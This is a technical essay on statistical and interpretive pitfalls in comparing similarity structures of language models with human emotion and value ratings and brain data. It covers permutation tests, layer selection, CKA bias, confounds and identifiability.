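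The *Mantel test* gets this right by shuffling items instead of pairs:

1. Calculate the correlation between the two tables.
2. Keep one table fixed and randomly reassign the item labels of the other, moving each row together with its matching column.
3. Calculate the correlation again, and repeat thousands of times.
4. The p-value is the share of all these correlations, counting the real one, that are at least as high as the real one.

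Each shuffle preserves the internal structure of both tables, including any outlier, and breaks only the link between them. The Mantel test compares the score with what these particular tables produce when their labels no longer match, whereas an ordinary p-value compares it with what a formula predicts for independent data. *Multivariate analyses in microbial ecology* describes a version in which one of the tables expresses a hypothesis instead of data, as with the Schwartz circle. Neuroscientists also use this test. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls it "stimulus-label randomization" and applies it to brain scans from four people, too few to support conclusions about people in general.

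This would probably make less difference for the values study than the extreme case suggests. The problem in that case comes from shared outliers, and a circle has none, since every value has the same set of similarities to the others. For a table like that, the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of at most about 0.077, compared with 0.073 under the ordinary formula for 190 independent pairs. The best score in the study, 0.51, is more than six of these standard deviations above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The published p-value for that score, below 10⁻¹³, is much harder to defend because it depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where the usual formula is least reliable. A practical number of shuffles couldn't confirm it either, because 9,999 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1 in 10,000.

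The Mantel test assumes that any relabelling would be equally likely if the maps were unrelated. This assumption fails when some items belong together for obvious reasons. *Inferential Structure Determination of Chromosomes from Single-Cell Hi-C Data* gives an example from biology, where points close together along a chromosome are also close in space. Shuffling the labels removes this pattern, so the shuffled scores are too low and the p-value is too small.

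The list of 20 values has a similar problem, because it includes four kinds of universalism and two each of power, security, conformity, benevolence and self-direction. A model that placed the members of each family close together would beat most shuffles, even if its overall arrangement looked nothing like a circle. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped items. Here, that could mean moving whole families around the circle while keeping their members together, which would test the more surprising part of the theory, the order of the families around the circle.

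### Sets too small to test

With only a few items, there may be too few different shuffles for any result to be significant. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether six moral foundations form the two groups of three that the older version of the theory predicts. Six items can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even if the predicted split fits best, a randomly chosen split would do as well a tenth of the time, so the p-value cannot go below 0.10. The test found no evidence of the predicted groups, but Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that no result could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

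The revised theory has two individualizing foundations and four binding ones, which helps only slightly. There are 15 ways to choose two foundations from six, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/15, or about 0.067. Abootorabi and colleagues report how much more similar foundations are within groups than between them, but give no p-value for the difference. An exact test on one model could not have reached 0.05, however clear the grouping was. Testing more layers of the same model would not help much, because it would use the same six foundations.

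One problem is that the theory predicts so little. If psychologists had measured how similar people find each pair of foundations, researchers could compare two full tables and test the match against all 720 ways of relabelling the six foundations. Even with full tables, the four emotions in the worked example are too few to give a low p-value. There are 24 ways to relabel them, but because the human ratings form a rectangle, four of these leave the human distances unchanged. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 4/24, or about 0.17, despite a correlation of 0.96.

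### How much a correlation over 45 words can tell us

Sofroniew and colleagues report correlations of 0.81 with human valence ratings and 0.66 with arousal ratings. Each data point is a word rather than a pair, so the problem of overlapping pairs does not arise. But only 45 words had human ratings, and a different 45 would have given somewhat different correlations.

The standard way to estimate this uncertainty converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly the same size everywhere:

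z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For valence, r = 0.81 gives a z of 1.127. With 45 words, the standard error is 1/√42, or 0.154, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.825 to 1.429. Converting back to correlations gives 0.68 to 0.89. The same calculation for arousal gives 0.45 to 0.80. The valence correlation is clearly strong, while the arousal correlation could be moderate to strong.

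Small differences between models are hard to interpret at this precision. Hollowell's valence correlation of 0.72, from a Gemma model, has an interval of 0.54 to 0.84, which overlaps most of Claude's interval. Because both models were tested on the same 45 words, testing the difference directly could be more sensitive than comparing intervals, but that would require each model's coordinates for every word, not just the two correlations.

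The intervals become very wide for shorter lists. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares six emotions across 21 combinations of model and source material. The median correlation between the first component and one set of human valence ratings is 0.90. With only six emotions, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.99, so it is not good evidence of a closer match than Claude's 0.81. The second components of two models correlate at −0.92, but the paper warns against concluding that the models order arousal in opposite ways. It treats all these correlations as descriptive, which seems right.

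These calculations treat the words as a random sample of emotion words, but nobody knows whether the 45 in the Claude study are easier or harder to arrange than the other 126.

A long list of words leaves little uncertainty about the size of a correlation, but it can make a weak one look impressive. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) used human ratings of 44,728 words and found correlations of 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, both with p-values below 10⁻¹⁶. The confidence interval around 0.71 is only about 0.01 wide. But despite its tiny p-value, the correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's arousal ratings.

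### Picking the best layer

A model with 32 layers gives researchers 32 chances to find a good match. If they report only the best one, the score will tend to be high even when no layer is related to the human ratings.

For 45 words, correlations between unrelated lists have a standard deviation of about 0.15, and the best of 32 independent tries would average about 0.31. Keeping the false alarm rate at 5% would require a threshold of about 0.25 for one layer chosen in advance, but about 0.43 for the best of 32. With six words, the best of 32 independent tries would exceed 0.83 about half the time. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers searched. Searching through components, extraction methods or sets of texts also inflates the best correlation.

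This is unlikely to explain Claude's valence result, because a correlation of 0.81 is far higher than such a search would normally produce by chance, and the arrangement was similar across most layers. It matters more for weaker correlations and shorter lists. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* avoids much of the problem by showing the correlation at every depth, so readers can see whether the peak is part of a broad rise or an isolated spike.

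Researchers can also choose the layer by a measure that does not involve the human map. Abootorabi and colleagues picked the layer where answers expressing a value were easiest to tell apart from neutral answers. Their 0.51 is still the highest score among seven extraction methods on that model, but the best of seven unrelated maps would average only about 0.10, so picking the best method cannot account for the result. With enough words, researchers can instead choose the layer using half of them and calculate the score on the other half.

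Even when chance plays no part, the best layer's score is not a fair summary of the model. A peak of 0.71 means that valence is easy to read at one depth, but the typical layer may score much lower.

### Resampling both people and items

Many claims compare two scores, such as the claim that a base model matches people better than its instruction-tuned version does. To support such a claim, the difference should hold for other people and for other items. The usual test covers only the people, by calculating each person's agreement with both models and checking whether agreement is consistently higher for one of them.

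Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that predicted brain responses equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then tested them on a smaller sample. A valid test should declare a winner no more than 5% of the time. Tests that allowed only for differences between people declared one more often as the number of people grew, reaching 60% with 40 people. One model will usually do slightly better on any sample of stimuli just by chance. Adding people makes the test more likely to detect that chance advantage, but doesn't show whether it would hold for other stimuli.

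Their solution is a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data. Each round draws as many people as the study had, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the items, leaves out any comparison of an item with its own copy, and recalculates the scores. The spread of the scores across rounds estimates how much the result would vary with new people and items.

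Resampling both at once creates a problem. The true variance of a score has a part due to the choice of people, a part due to the choice of items, and a part due to measurement noise (including interactions between people and items). Resampling people alone picks up the noise as well, and so does resampling items alone. Resampling both picks it up three times. Schütt and colleagues therefore run all three versions and combine their variances:

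corrected variance = 2 × (people-only + items-only) − both

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the true variance is 6, made up of 1 from people, 4 from items and 1 from noise. Resampling only people gives 1 + 1 = 2, and resampling only items gives 4 + 1 = 5. Resampling both gives 1 + 4 + 3 = 8, which is too high because it counts the noise three times. The corrected figure is 2 × (2 + 5) − 8 = 6, which matches the true variance.

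One test of the method used artificial brain data generated from one layer of an image-recognition network, to check whether the analysis could identify that layer. A wrong layer scored significantly higher than the right one in only 0.3% of simulations. The uncertainty estimates were accurate with at least 20 people and 40 items. With fewer items, they tended to be too large, which makes the test conservative.

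By that standard, the 45 rated emotions are just enough, but 20 values and six foundations are too few. The meaning of resampling values is also less clear, because the 20 on the circle are the whole theory, not a sample from a longer list. Resampling people is a bigger problem and often impossible, because published emotion ratings are usually averages and the Schwartz formula has no participants.

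### Wide networks, deep networks and the Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim about shared geometry is the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that networks trained on different kinds of data grow more alike as they become more capable, because they converge on a common statistical model of reality. If so, we might expect human concepts to have the same geometry too. Part of the evidence was that similarity between language models and image models rises with model size. Gröger and colleagues show that much of this rise comes from how researchers calculated the similarity scores.

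One problem is that unrelated activations can have a high CKA when their width, the number of entries in each activation, is large relative to the number of items. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors of width d, with equal, independent variation in every direction, the expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d). That is about 0.5 for 1,024 items with a width of 1,024, and about 0.96 for 171 items with a width of 4,000. Random vectors in a very wide space are nearly at right angles to each other, so each table has large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and any two such tables look alike.

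Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the baseline is usually lower, but it still rises with width. Gröger and colleagues fed the same inputs to pairs of unrelated random networks and found that raw CKA rose as the networks got wider. The problem is much smaller when one map has few dimensions. For example, comparing 171 random vectors of width 4,000 with random ratings on two scales would give a CKA of about 0.1. RSA avoids the problem because it leaves out the diagonal and its correlation step subtracts the average. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, the RSA score for unrelated data stayed near zero at every width.

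The other problem is that deeper networks have more chances to look similar. The earlier work compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues use the same idea as the Mantel test:

1. Calculate the similarity for every pair of layers and record the highest.
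2. Shuffle the items of one network, using the same shuffle for all its layers, so that an image of a dog might now be paired with a caption about a bridge.
3. Repeat the whole search and record the highest score again. Do this at least 200 times.
4. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order, and take as the threshold τ the value that marks off the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
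5. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

calibrated score = max[(score − τ)/(1 − τ), 0]

If the raw score is 0.85 and τ is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.25. If τ is 0.20, it is 0.81. Each shuffle has to repeat the search for the highest-scoring pair of layers. Calibrating every pair separately and then taking the maximum inflated the scores again.

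They applied this to 204 pairings of a language model with an image model, using 1,024 images and their captions. For each kind of score, they measured how strongly similarity rose with the language model's capability:

| Score | What it compares | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All similarities at once | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | Fit after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
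| Unbiased CKA | As CKA, corrected for the diagonal | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which 10 items lie closest to each item | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The rise in overall similarity mostly disappeared, but the rise in shared neighbours barely changed. Tests on video models gave the same pattern. The networks became more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks with the same geometry would also have the same neighbourhoods.

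The remaining correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA could easily be chance, because the 204 pairings involve only 12 language models and so are no more independent than the 190 pairs of values. All 204 pairings were still significantly more similar than shuffled ones, even by the global scores, so the networks do have something in common overall. But most of the evidence for the stronger claim, that they have more in common as they improve, did not hold up.

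These results concern images and captions, so they cannot settle whether a language model's emotions are arranged like a person's. They do suggest separating claims about neighbours, such as that joy lies near delight, from claims about the whole map, such as that emotions form a circle or that power lies opposite universalism. The similarity that held up in these results was between neighbours. Yet the usual scores for emotions and values mostly measure the overall arrangement, and a rank correlation over thousands of pairs is a very weak test of whether the neighbours are right.

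## High scores produced by something other than shared concepts

A significance test can rule out chance as the reason two maps match, but not a *confound*, a factor other than the one of interest that produces the same result. Neuroscientists have studied this problem mainly by comparing brains with image-recognition networks, where they can introduce a confound deliberately and measure its effect on the score.

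### Networks that relied on a patch

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) starts with two simple systems that receive the same points on a flat sheet. One treats points as similar when they are close together, and the other when they lie in the same direction from the origin. Suppose the points form two clusters, centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1). Points in the same cluster are close together and in similar directions, and points in different clusters are neither, so the two systems' similarity matrices are highly correlated. If the centres move to (1, 1) and (8, 8), they are still about 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction, so the correlation is low.

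Dujmović and colleagues call it a *mimic effect* when systems that work differently have similar matrices, and a *modulation effect* when the score depends on which items the researcher tests.

They then produced both effects with real brain data. Other researchers had recorded from macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, while the animals viewed 3,200 images of eight kinds of object, such as boats, faces and fruits. Dujmović and colleagues calculated how much the brain responses differed between each pair of categories. They added a five-pixel-wide white patch to every image, in a position that depended only on the category. They made three versions of the images and trained separate networks on each.

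| Condition | Position of the patches | Similarity to macaque cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Close together for categories with similar brain responses | As high as for a normally trained network |
| Uncorrelated | Unrelated to the brain responses | Lower |
| Negative | Far apart for categories with similar brain responses | Lowest |

All these networks learned to classify images by the patch alone. On images without the patch, their accuracy fell to about chance and their similarity to macaque cortex was low. When the patch was present, the networks in the positive condition matched the brain recordings about as well as a network that had learned to recognize the objects. The supplement, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports no significant difference between the two (t(23) = 0.89, p = 0.38). The lack of a significant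 difference doesn't prove they were equal, but the patch networks scored higher than the normal ones when the researchers compared all 3,200 images individually instead of by category.

A similar experiment used photographs from ten categories, each with a single pixel whose position indicated the category. When the distances between pixel positions followed a normally trained network's distances between categories, networks that relied on the pixel resembled that network about as closely as two normally trained networks resemble each other.

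The researchers had placed the cues using the same distances they wanted to match, so one could object that they rigged the results. They therefore ran another experiment in which they placed the pixels by hand, using only an obvious hierarchy of categories. Pixels for animate things were closer to each other than to those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. Networks trained on these images matched recordings from human inferior temporal cortex as well as normal networks did (t(28) = 0.46, p = 0.65), while networks trained with randomly placed pixels matched the recordings less well.

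This experiment matters most for language models, because emotions have an obvious hierarchy too. Pleasant emotions differ from unpleasant ones, and among the unpleasant ones, kinds of anger differ from kinds of sadness. Any feature of a text that follows this hierarchy could produce a high score, even if it has little to do with emotion.

None of these experiments shows that a confound produced any published result, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge. The animals and people also never saw the patches or pixels, whereas both systems would see a natural confound. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, found a natural confound in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well their activations predict brain responses. They took 168 pairs of images, each pair showing the same object in the same pose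 on different backgrounds. When they gave a network one image and tried to predict a macaque's response to the other, the prediction score fell by more than half. The networks and macaques may well have responded similarly to the backgrounds, but the benchmark is meant to measure how they recognize objects.

### Similarity from the task and from the inputs

The analysis can also create a pattern that is not in the brain. In functional MRI, the signal peaks about six seconds after neurons become active, so responses to events close together in time overlap, and researchers use a regression to separate them. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, applied standard RSA to scans of people doing a decision task with 16 conditions, some of which often followed certain others. The similarity matrix grouped the conditions in a way that reflected the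 structure of the task. But when they replaced the scans with random noise and kept the same timing and analysis, they got almost the same matrix. The noise matrix accounted for about 84% of the variance between pairs of conditions in the real one.

The formula for the regression shows where the pattern comes from:

estimated response = true response + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

Here ε is the noise and X holds the expected time course of the response to each condition. The added error depends on X, and therefore on the order and timing of the task. Suppose two conditions have expected time courses of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5. Even if the noise is completely random, the errors in the two estimated responses will have a correlation of −0.5. Where the responses overlap, the data contain only their sum, so if the regression overestimates one response, it tends to underestimate the other.

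Comparing responses from separate scanning runs helps, but not every experiment allows it. Cai and colleagues developed a Bayesian version of RSA that estimates the similarities directly from the scans, without first estimating each response. It greatly reduces the bias, though some remains when the signal is very weak. Most claims about emotions and values are based on ratings instead of scans, so this bias does not affect them, but the test with noise would still be useful. Researchers could shuffle the emotion labels among their stories and extract the vectors again. Any consistent pattern that remained would have to come from the procedure.

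Two networks can also score as similar because they were given the same inputs. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained one. On 20 images, the random networks' first layers had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images. Even a random layer tends to give similar outputs for similar pictures, so the similarities among the pictures appear in both networks' similarity tables.

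To correct for this, Cui and colleagues calculated a table K⁰ of the similarities among the raw images and subtracted as much of it as possible from each network's table K:

corrected K = K − αK⁰

where α is the number that makes the remaining entries as small as possible overall. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72, which is the right order. The 0.43 is still high for two random networks. It may partly reflect CKA's tendency to give high scores to wide layers when there are few items.

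In a larger test, the correction worked only in early layers. Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on one set of images with a network trained on another, and checked whether each pair scored higher than pairs of random networks. With corrected CKA, every pair did in the first four of the networks' eight blocks of layers. With ordinary CKA, either none or 28% did in the fourth block, depending on how the researchers made the random networks. But from the fifth block on, at most 4% did even with the correction. The deeper layers may really have differed, since the networks had learned from different images, or raw pixel similarity may be the wrong thing to subtract after so much processing. Studies of emotions and values mostly use middle or late layers, so a similar correction for language would probably need to account for more than raw input similarity.

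### How far the remedies work

Dujmović and colleagues say they object to the conclusions people draw from RSA, not to the method. They recommend choosing stimuli that separate competing explanations. In ordinary photographs, for example, balloons and light bulbs are alike in both shape and shine, so a system that responds to shape can have much the same matrix as one that responds to shine. Adding matte balloons would separate the two. Choosing stimuli this way is the most convincing remedy, but it works only for explanations that someone has thought of. After Malhotra and Bowers changed the backgrounds, they still could not rule out that the remaining score came from the objects' texture instead of their shape.

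Another remedy is to test several models on the same data and see which does best. This is better than reporting a single model's score, but there may be no clear winner. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compared nine networks, with 8 to 201 layers, to human inferior temporal cortex and found that all of them predicted it. The ranking of models can also depend on the choice of measure, as *Only Brains Align with Brains* notes.

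Avitan and Golan tested whether such a comparison identifies the right model. They used each of 20 vision models in turn to generate artificial human answers, then fitted all 20 to those answers to see which predicted them best. The model that had generated the answers came out best less than 80% of the time, even with millions of answers. This was partly because they adjusted the weights of every model's features to fit the data, which helped the wrong models match the right one. When Schütt and colleagues ran their simulation with fixed geometries, a wrong layer rarely scored higher than the right one. The emotion and value studies also mostly use fixed geometries, which is an advantage. But a comparison can only identify an explanation that researchers include, and few would have thought to include a patch detector.

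Better estimators correct bias in the similarity score, which is a different problem. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) found that mismatching the stimuli in real brain data barely changed ordinary CKA, while debiased CKA was positive only when the stimuli were correctly matched. This is a good reason to use debiased CKA, but debiasing would not have exposed the patch networks. The distances between categories in those networks did correlate with those in macaques, so a better estimator would only measure that correlation more accurately.

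### Language models against simple baselines

The most thorough checks on language models come from studies that use the models' activations to predict brain activity. These studies usually fit a regression on some sentences and test it on others, so their scores differ from RSA scores, but the same confounds can affect both.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed data behind an influential report that GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, could predict all the explainable brain activity in one dataset. In two experiments, people had read short passages in a scanner. The earlier work had divided the sentences at random, so the regression could be trained on one sentence in a passage and tested on its neighbour. Brain scans taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading. With this random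 division, a predictor based only on which scans were close together in the same passage did better than GPT2-XL.

Feghhi and colleagues then kept each passage whole and found that sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 98% and 100% of what an untrained GPT2-XL could predict in the two experiments. For the trained model, they added *static embeddings*, which give each word the same vector whatever its context. They made these by averaging a model's context-dependent vectors for each word. Length, position and the static embeddings together accounted for 81% and 90% of what the trained model could predict. Replacing the static vectors with GloVe, an older set based on which words occur near each other, gave similar results. The datasets were small, and Feghhi and colleagues note that more data per person might show a much bigger advantage for complex features.

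The same group extended the criticism in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. A reviewer writes in *Open reviews* (2025) that the error of randomly dividing the data affects "a particular thread of papers", so it does not discredit the whole field. By contrast, *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) found correlations of up to 0.65 between models and brains. The correlations survived a reduction in the number of dimensions and were specific to models trained on human language. Those checks make it unlikely that the match is just a product of activations having many dimensions. However, including information about position changed the scores considerably, so they may still partly reflect where words come in a text.

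*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set a much stricter standard, requiring a model to beat both simple features and the best of several controls, such as random features with the same number of dimensions and the model's own features shifted in time. One part of the test, similar in spirit to RSA, checks whether a model's pattern of similarity to different parts of the brain resembles the pattern another brain would give. The resemblance was positive in 1,224 of 2,304 comparisons, but none passed the test against the best control. None of the 146 final comparisons passed overall.

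To check whether the test was too strict, Jia also put one brain recording in place of the model. The recording passed the RSA-like part on all nine summary measures in one dataset but on none in another, so the models' failure in the second dataset means little. Requiring a model to beat the best of several controls could also hide a real but weak match. Jia's result is good evidence that positive scores are easy to get without the model's language processing, but weaker evidence that the models and brains have nothing further in common.

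### Confounds in maps of emotions and values

For language models, *word co-occurrence* is the most obvious confound. Joy and delight appear in similar sentences, so a simple count of nearby words would put them close together. To check for this, researchers can build a third similarity matrix from static embeddings or word counts, as some emotion studies have done, and calculate a *partial correlation*. This measures how well the model matches people after removing what both share with the third matrix:

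partial correlation = (r_MH − r_MC × r_HC) / √((1 − r_MC²)(1 − r_HC²))

where M is the model, H the human table and C the co-occurrence table. Suppose the model and the human table correlate at 0.6, and each correlates with the co-occurrence table at 0.7. The partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.22.

A fall from 0.6 to 0.22 would mean that word statistics alone could produce most of the match, and that the model's processing of context adds little. It would not make the original match false. People probably write about joy and delight in similar ways because they think of them as similar, so subtracting co-occurrence also removes some of the human arrangement. An imperfect co-occurrence table can also remove too little, so a small remaining correlation is not strong evidence that the match depends on more than word statistics.

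*Shared wording* in the test texts can also produce a high score, even if the model has learned nothing. Stories about grief and stories about sadness both mention funerals and tears, and averaging activations over a whole story preserves some of that vocabulary. In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022), Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues found that untrained language models could explain some brain activity because they captured how similarly the brain responds to identical words. Training improved the match. Researchers could therefore run their emotion stories through an untrained copy of the model and compare its map with the human one. If the untrained model scored nearly as high as the trained one, the wording of the stories would be enough to explain the match. A map based on word counts and sentence lengths would be another useful baseline.

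An untrained model would miss some of this confound, because it has not learned that "sobbing" and "weeping" are similar. A stronger test would use stories that separate emotion from events, much like changing the background behind an object in a photograph. For example, two stories could each put a person on the same diving board, one terrified and one thrilled, and share as much wording as possible. If the model's vectors still separated terror from thrill and placed both near the right neighbours, the setting could not be the reason. Researchers can control language much more easily than photographs, so they have less excuse for omitting this test. Reblitz-Richardson's matched neutral sentences apply the same idea to morality.

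Another problem arises when a model writes the texts to fit the labels. If Claude writes one story about "fear" and another about "panic", the stories reflect its idea of how the two differ. Another model may then produce the same arrangement just by reading them accurately. When Claude reads its own stories, the arrangement does come from Claude, but the vectors may reflect how it portrays emotions on request more than how it ordinarily represents them. The best control would be texts by people who either reported what they felt while writing or wrote for some other purpose, with readers labeling the emotion later. Researchers could extract the vectors from one set of writers' texts and test them on another's. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* used stories by two models, which helps separate the writer's influence from the reader's, but both models may have learned the same conventions for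 writing about fear.

Finally, the psychological theories are probably in the training data, since descriptions of Russell's emotion circle and Schwartz's values are easy to find online. A model trained on these descriptions could reproduce the diagrams when answering a questionnaire. The same problem could affect vectors derived from stories, but it is less likely because a story about a frightened person does little to cue a theory.

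To test for this, researchers could collect human judgments after the model's training cutoff and look for pairs of concepts where those judgments disagree with the published diagram. A model that matched the diagram on those pairs would probably have learned the theory, while one that matched the people would have learned something the diagram does not contain. The evenly spaced version of the Schwartz circle should have many such pairs, because people are unlikely to judge every pair of neighbouring values equally similar. Researchers could also train a small model on text with the psychology removed, but this would be expensive, and a filter that caught textbooks might still miss the magazine quizzes and self-help books that repeat their ideas.

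## What matching similarities leave undetermined

Suppose a study avoids every problem described so far. Its texts contain no stray cues, and it has a high score that chance cannot explain. The study may still lack *identifiability*, meaning that its data are not enough to distinguish the true explanation from its rivals. This happens when several quite different systems would produce the same similarity matrix.

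### Swapping joy and fear

In the four-emotion example, people's ratings put joy, calm, fear and sadness at the corners of a rectangle, and the model's dissimilarities matched the human distances with a rank correlation of 0.96. We could now swap the model's vectors for joy and fear, and also swap those for calm and sadness.

| Pair | Human rank | Model rank before | Model rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
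| joy–calm | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| fear–sadness | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| joy–fear | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| calm–sadness | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| calm–fear | 5.5 | 5 | 6 |
| joy–sadness | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |

The swap puts the unpleasant emotions where the pleasant ones were, which reflects the rectangle without changing its shape. The only ranks that change places belong to pairs that tie in the human column, so the correlation is still 0.96.

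If the rest of the network stayed the same, the swapped model would react to joyful stories the way it used to react to frightening ones. RSA would not reveal this, because the experimenter supplies the labels. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) points out that the method assumes a fixed mapping between the same items in the two systems. A vector is labeled "joy" because it was extracted from stories about joy. The extraction is reasonable evidence of what the vector responds to, but in this example the RSA score adds no further evidence.

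The evenly spaced Schwartz circle has more symmetries than the rectangle. A circle of 20 values can be rotated into 20 positions, with or without a flip, so 40 relabellings leave the predicted similarities unchanged. Any model's score against the circle is therefore the same under all 40, including the half-turn that swaps every value with its opposite.

Real data are less regular, which weakens the problem. With dozens of emotions at uneven distances, a wrong relabelling will usually fit worse than the right one. If the pattern is irregular enough, it should even be possible to hide the labels and recover them from the distances alone. *Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport* attempts this by searching for the pairing that brings two dissimilarity matrices, D and D′, into the closest agreement:

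minimize Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Γᵢₖ is the share of item i in one system that the method assigns to item k in the other, and the sum is over all combinations of items. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) used this method to compare how people and GPT models judge the similarity of colours.

Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025), in *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, applied both methods to emotion. People had watched 550 short videos and rated what they felt, using 80 emotion categories in all. The researchers asked Google's Gemini to estimate those ratings, then compared how similar each pair of videos was in Gemini's ratings and in the human ones. They also split the human ratings into two groups to see how closely people's ratings match each other.

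| Measure | Two groups of people | People and Gemini | Shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between matrices | 0.859 | 0.558 | About 0 |
| Videos matched to themselves without labels | 16.36% | 2.36% | 1.01–1.23% |
| Videos matched to the right one of ten categories | 66.18% | 50.5% | 17.3–19.4% |

Despite a correlation of 0.558, the method could match hardly any individual videos without the labels. It did much better at matching broad categories of videos that evoke similar feelings. A second set of 2,184 videos gave almost the same result, with a correlation of 0.555, 1.69% of videos matched and 54.6% placed in the right category. Noise must explain some of the failures, since even between two groups of people the method matched only about one video in six. But the gap between people and Gemini was much wider for individual videos than for categories.

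This test used Gemini's answers rather than its activations, but researchers could run the same test on concept vectors. If the method recovered most of the labels for 171 emotions, a map that swaps emotions would no longer be a plausible alternative. If it recovered only "pleasant" and "unpleasant", the match would support a much coarser claim than the number of emotions suggests.

### What a table of dot products fixes

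Even with the right labels, the similarities do not determine the activations. A classical theorem, which Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth use in their analysis, says exactly how much they leave open. Two sets of vectors have the same table of dot products if and only if a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, turns one set into the other. (If one system has fewer units, we can add zeros to its vectors to make them the same length.)

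One direction is straightforward, because rotations and reflections preserve lengths and angles. For the other, suppose that v₁, …, vₖ and w₁, …, wₖ have the same dot products. Take the rule that sends any combination Σ aᵢvᵢ to the same combination of the other vectors, Σ aᵢwᵢ. The squared length of the first is

|Σ aᵢvᵢ|² = Σ aᵢaⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

and the squared length of the second has the same value, since all the dot products agree. The rule therefore preserves every length, and a linear rule that does so can only be a rotation, a reflection or a mixture of the two.

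An exact match therefore fixes the entire shape formed by the items. The usual scores fix less, because cosines leave out the lengths of the vectors, a perfect rank correlation fixes only how the pairs rank by similarity, and published correlations are well below 1. The theorem also covers only the items in the table, so two systems could agree on 171 emotions and disagree on another.

An exact match in similarities does not determine the role of each neuron. Suppose one neuron responds only to fear and another only to joy, so that fear is (1, 0) and joy is (0, 1). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now help represent both emotions, but each vector still has length 1 and their dot product is still 0.

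*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) tested this by deliberately changing the neurons' roles. The researchers trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and gave some of them an additional objective that pushed each hidden neuron to specialize in one digit. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate. The average similarity between specialized and ordinary networks was 0.961 by RSA and 0.976 by CKA. Between ordinary networks it was 0.958 and 0.976, so neither measure detected the change. But a measure of how the neurons were organized fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialized networks also used more separate pathways for different digits and did somewhat worse on heavily blurred images, with 28% accuracy instead of 32%.

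They found something similar in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. RSA and CKA stayed close to their maximum with only 5% of the neurons, even when they picked those neurons at random. A high score can therefore come from a small part of a system without showing what the rest is doing.

Philosophers of science have turned this into a general argument about explanation. A model explains a capacity by its mechanism only if the model's parts correspond to the parts of the real system and the dependencies between them correspond to real causes. Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that representational similarity analysis (RSA) is not enough to identify the mechanism, because many arrangements of neurons produce the same geometry and different measures of dissimilarity support different mechanisms.

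Grujičić's example is a 2014 brain-scanning study by Ramírez and colleagues of how a face-sensitive area responds to faces turned at five angles. One hypothesis was that each neuron responds most strongly to a single view, and the other was that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as 45 degrees left and 45 degrees right. Comparing activity patterns by correlation favoured the single-view hypothesis, but with straight-line distance the two hypotheses fitted equally well. Unlike distance, correlation ignores the overall strength of a response, so choosing between the two measures requires some idea of whether the brain uses that strength. Grujičić thinks researchers usually lack a good reason for their choice. Her argument is about vision research, but the same problem applies to studies of emotion that use cosine by default.

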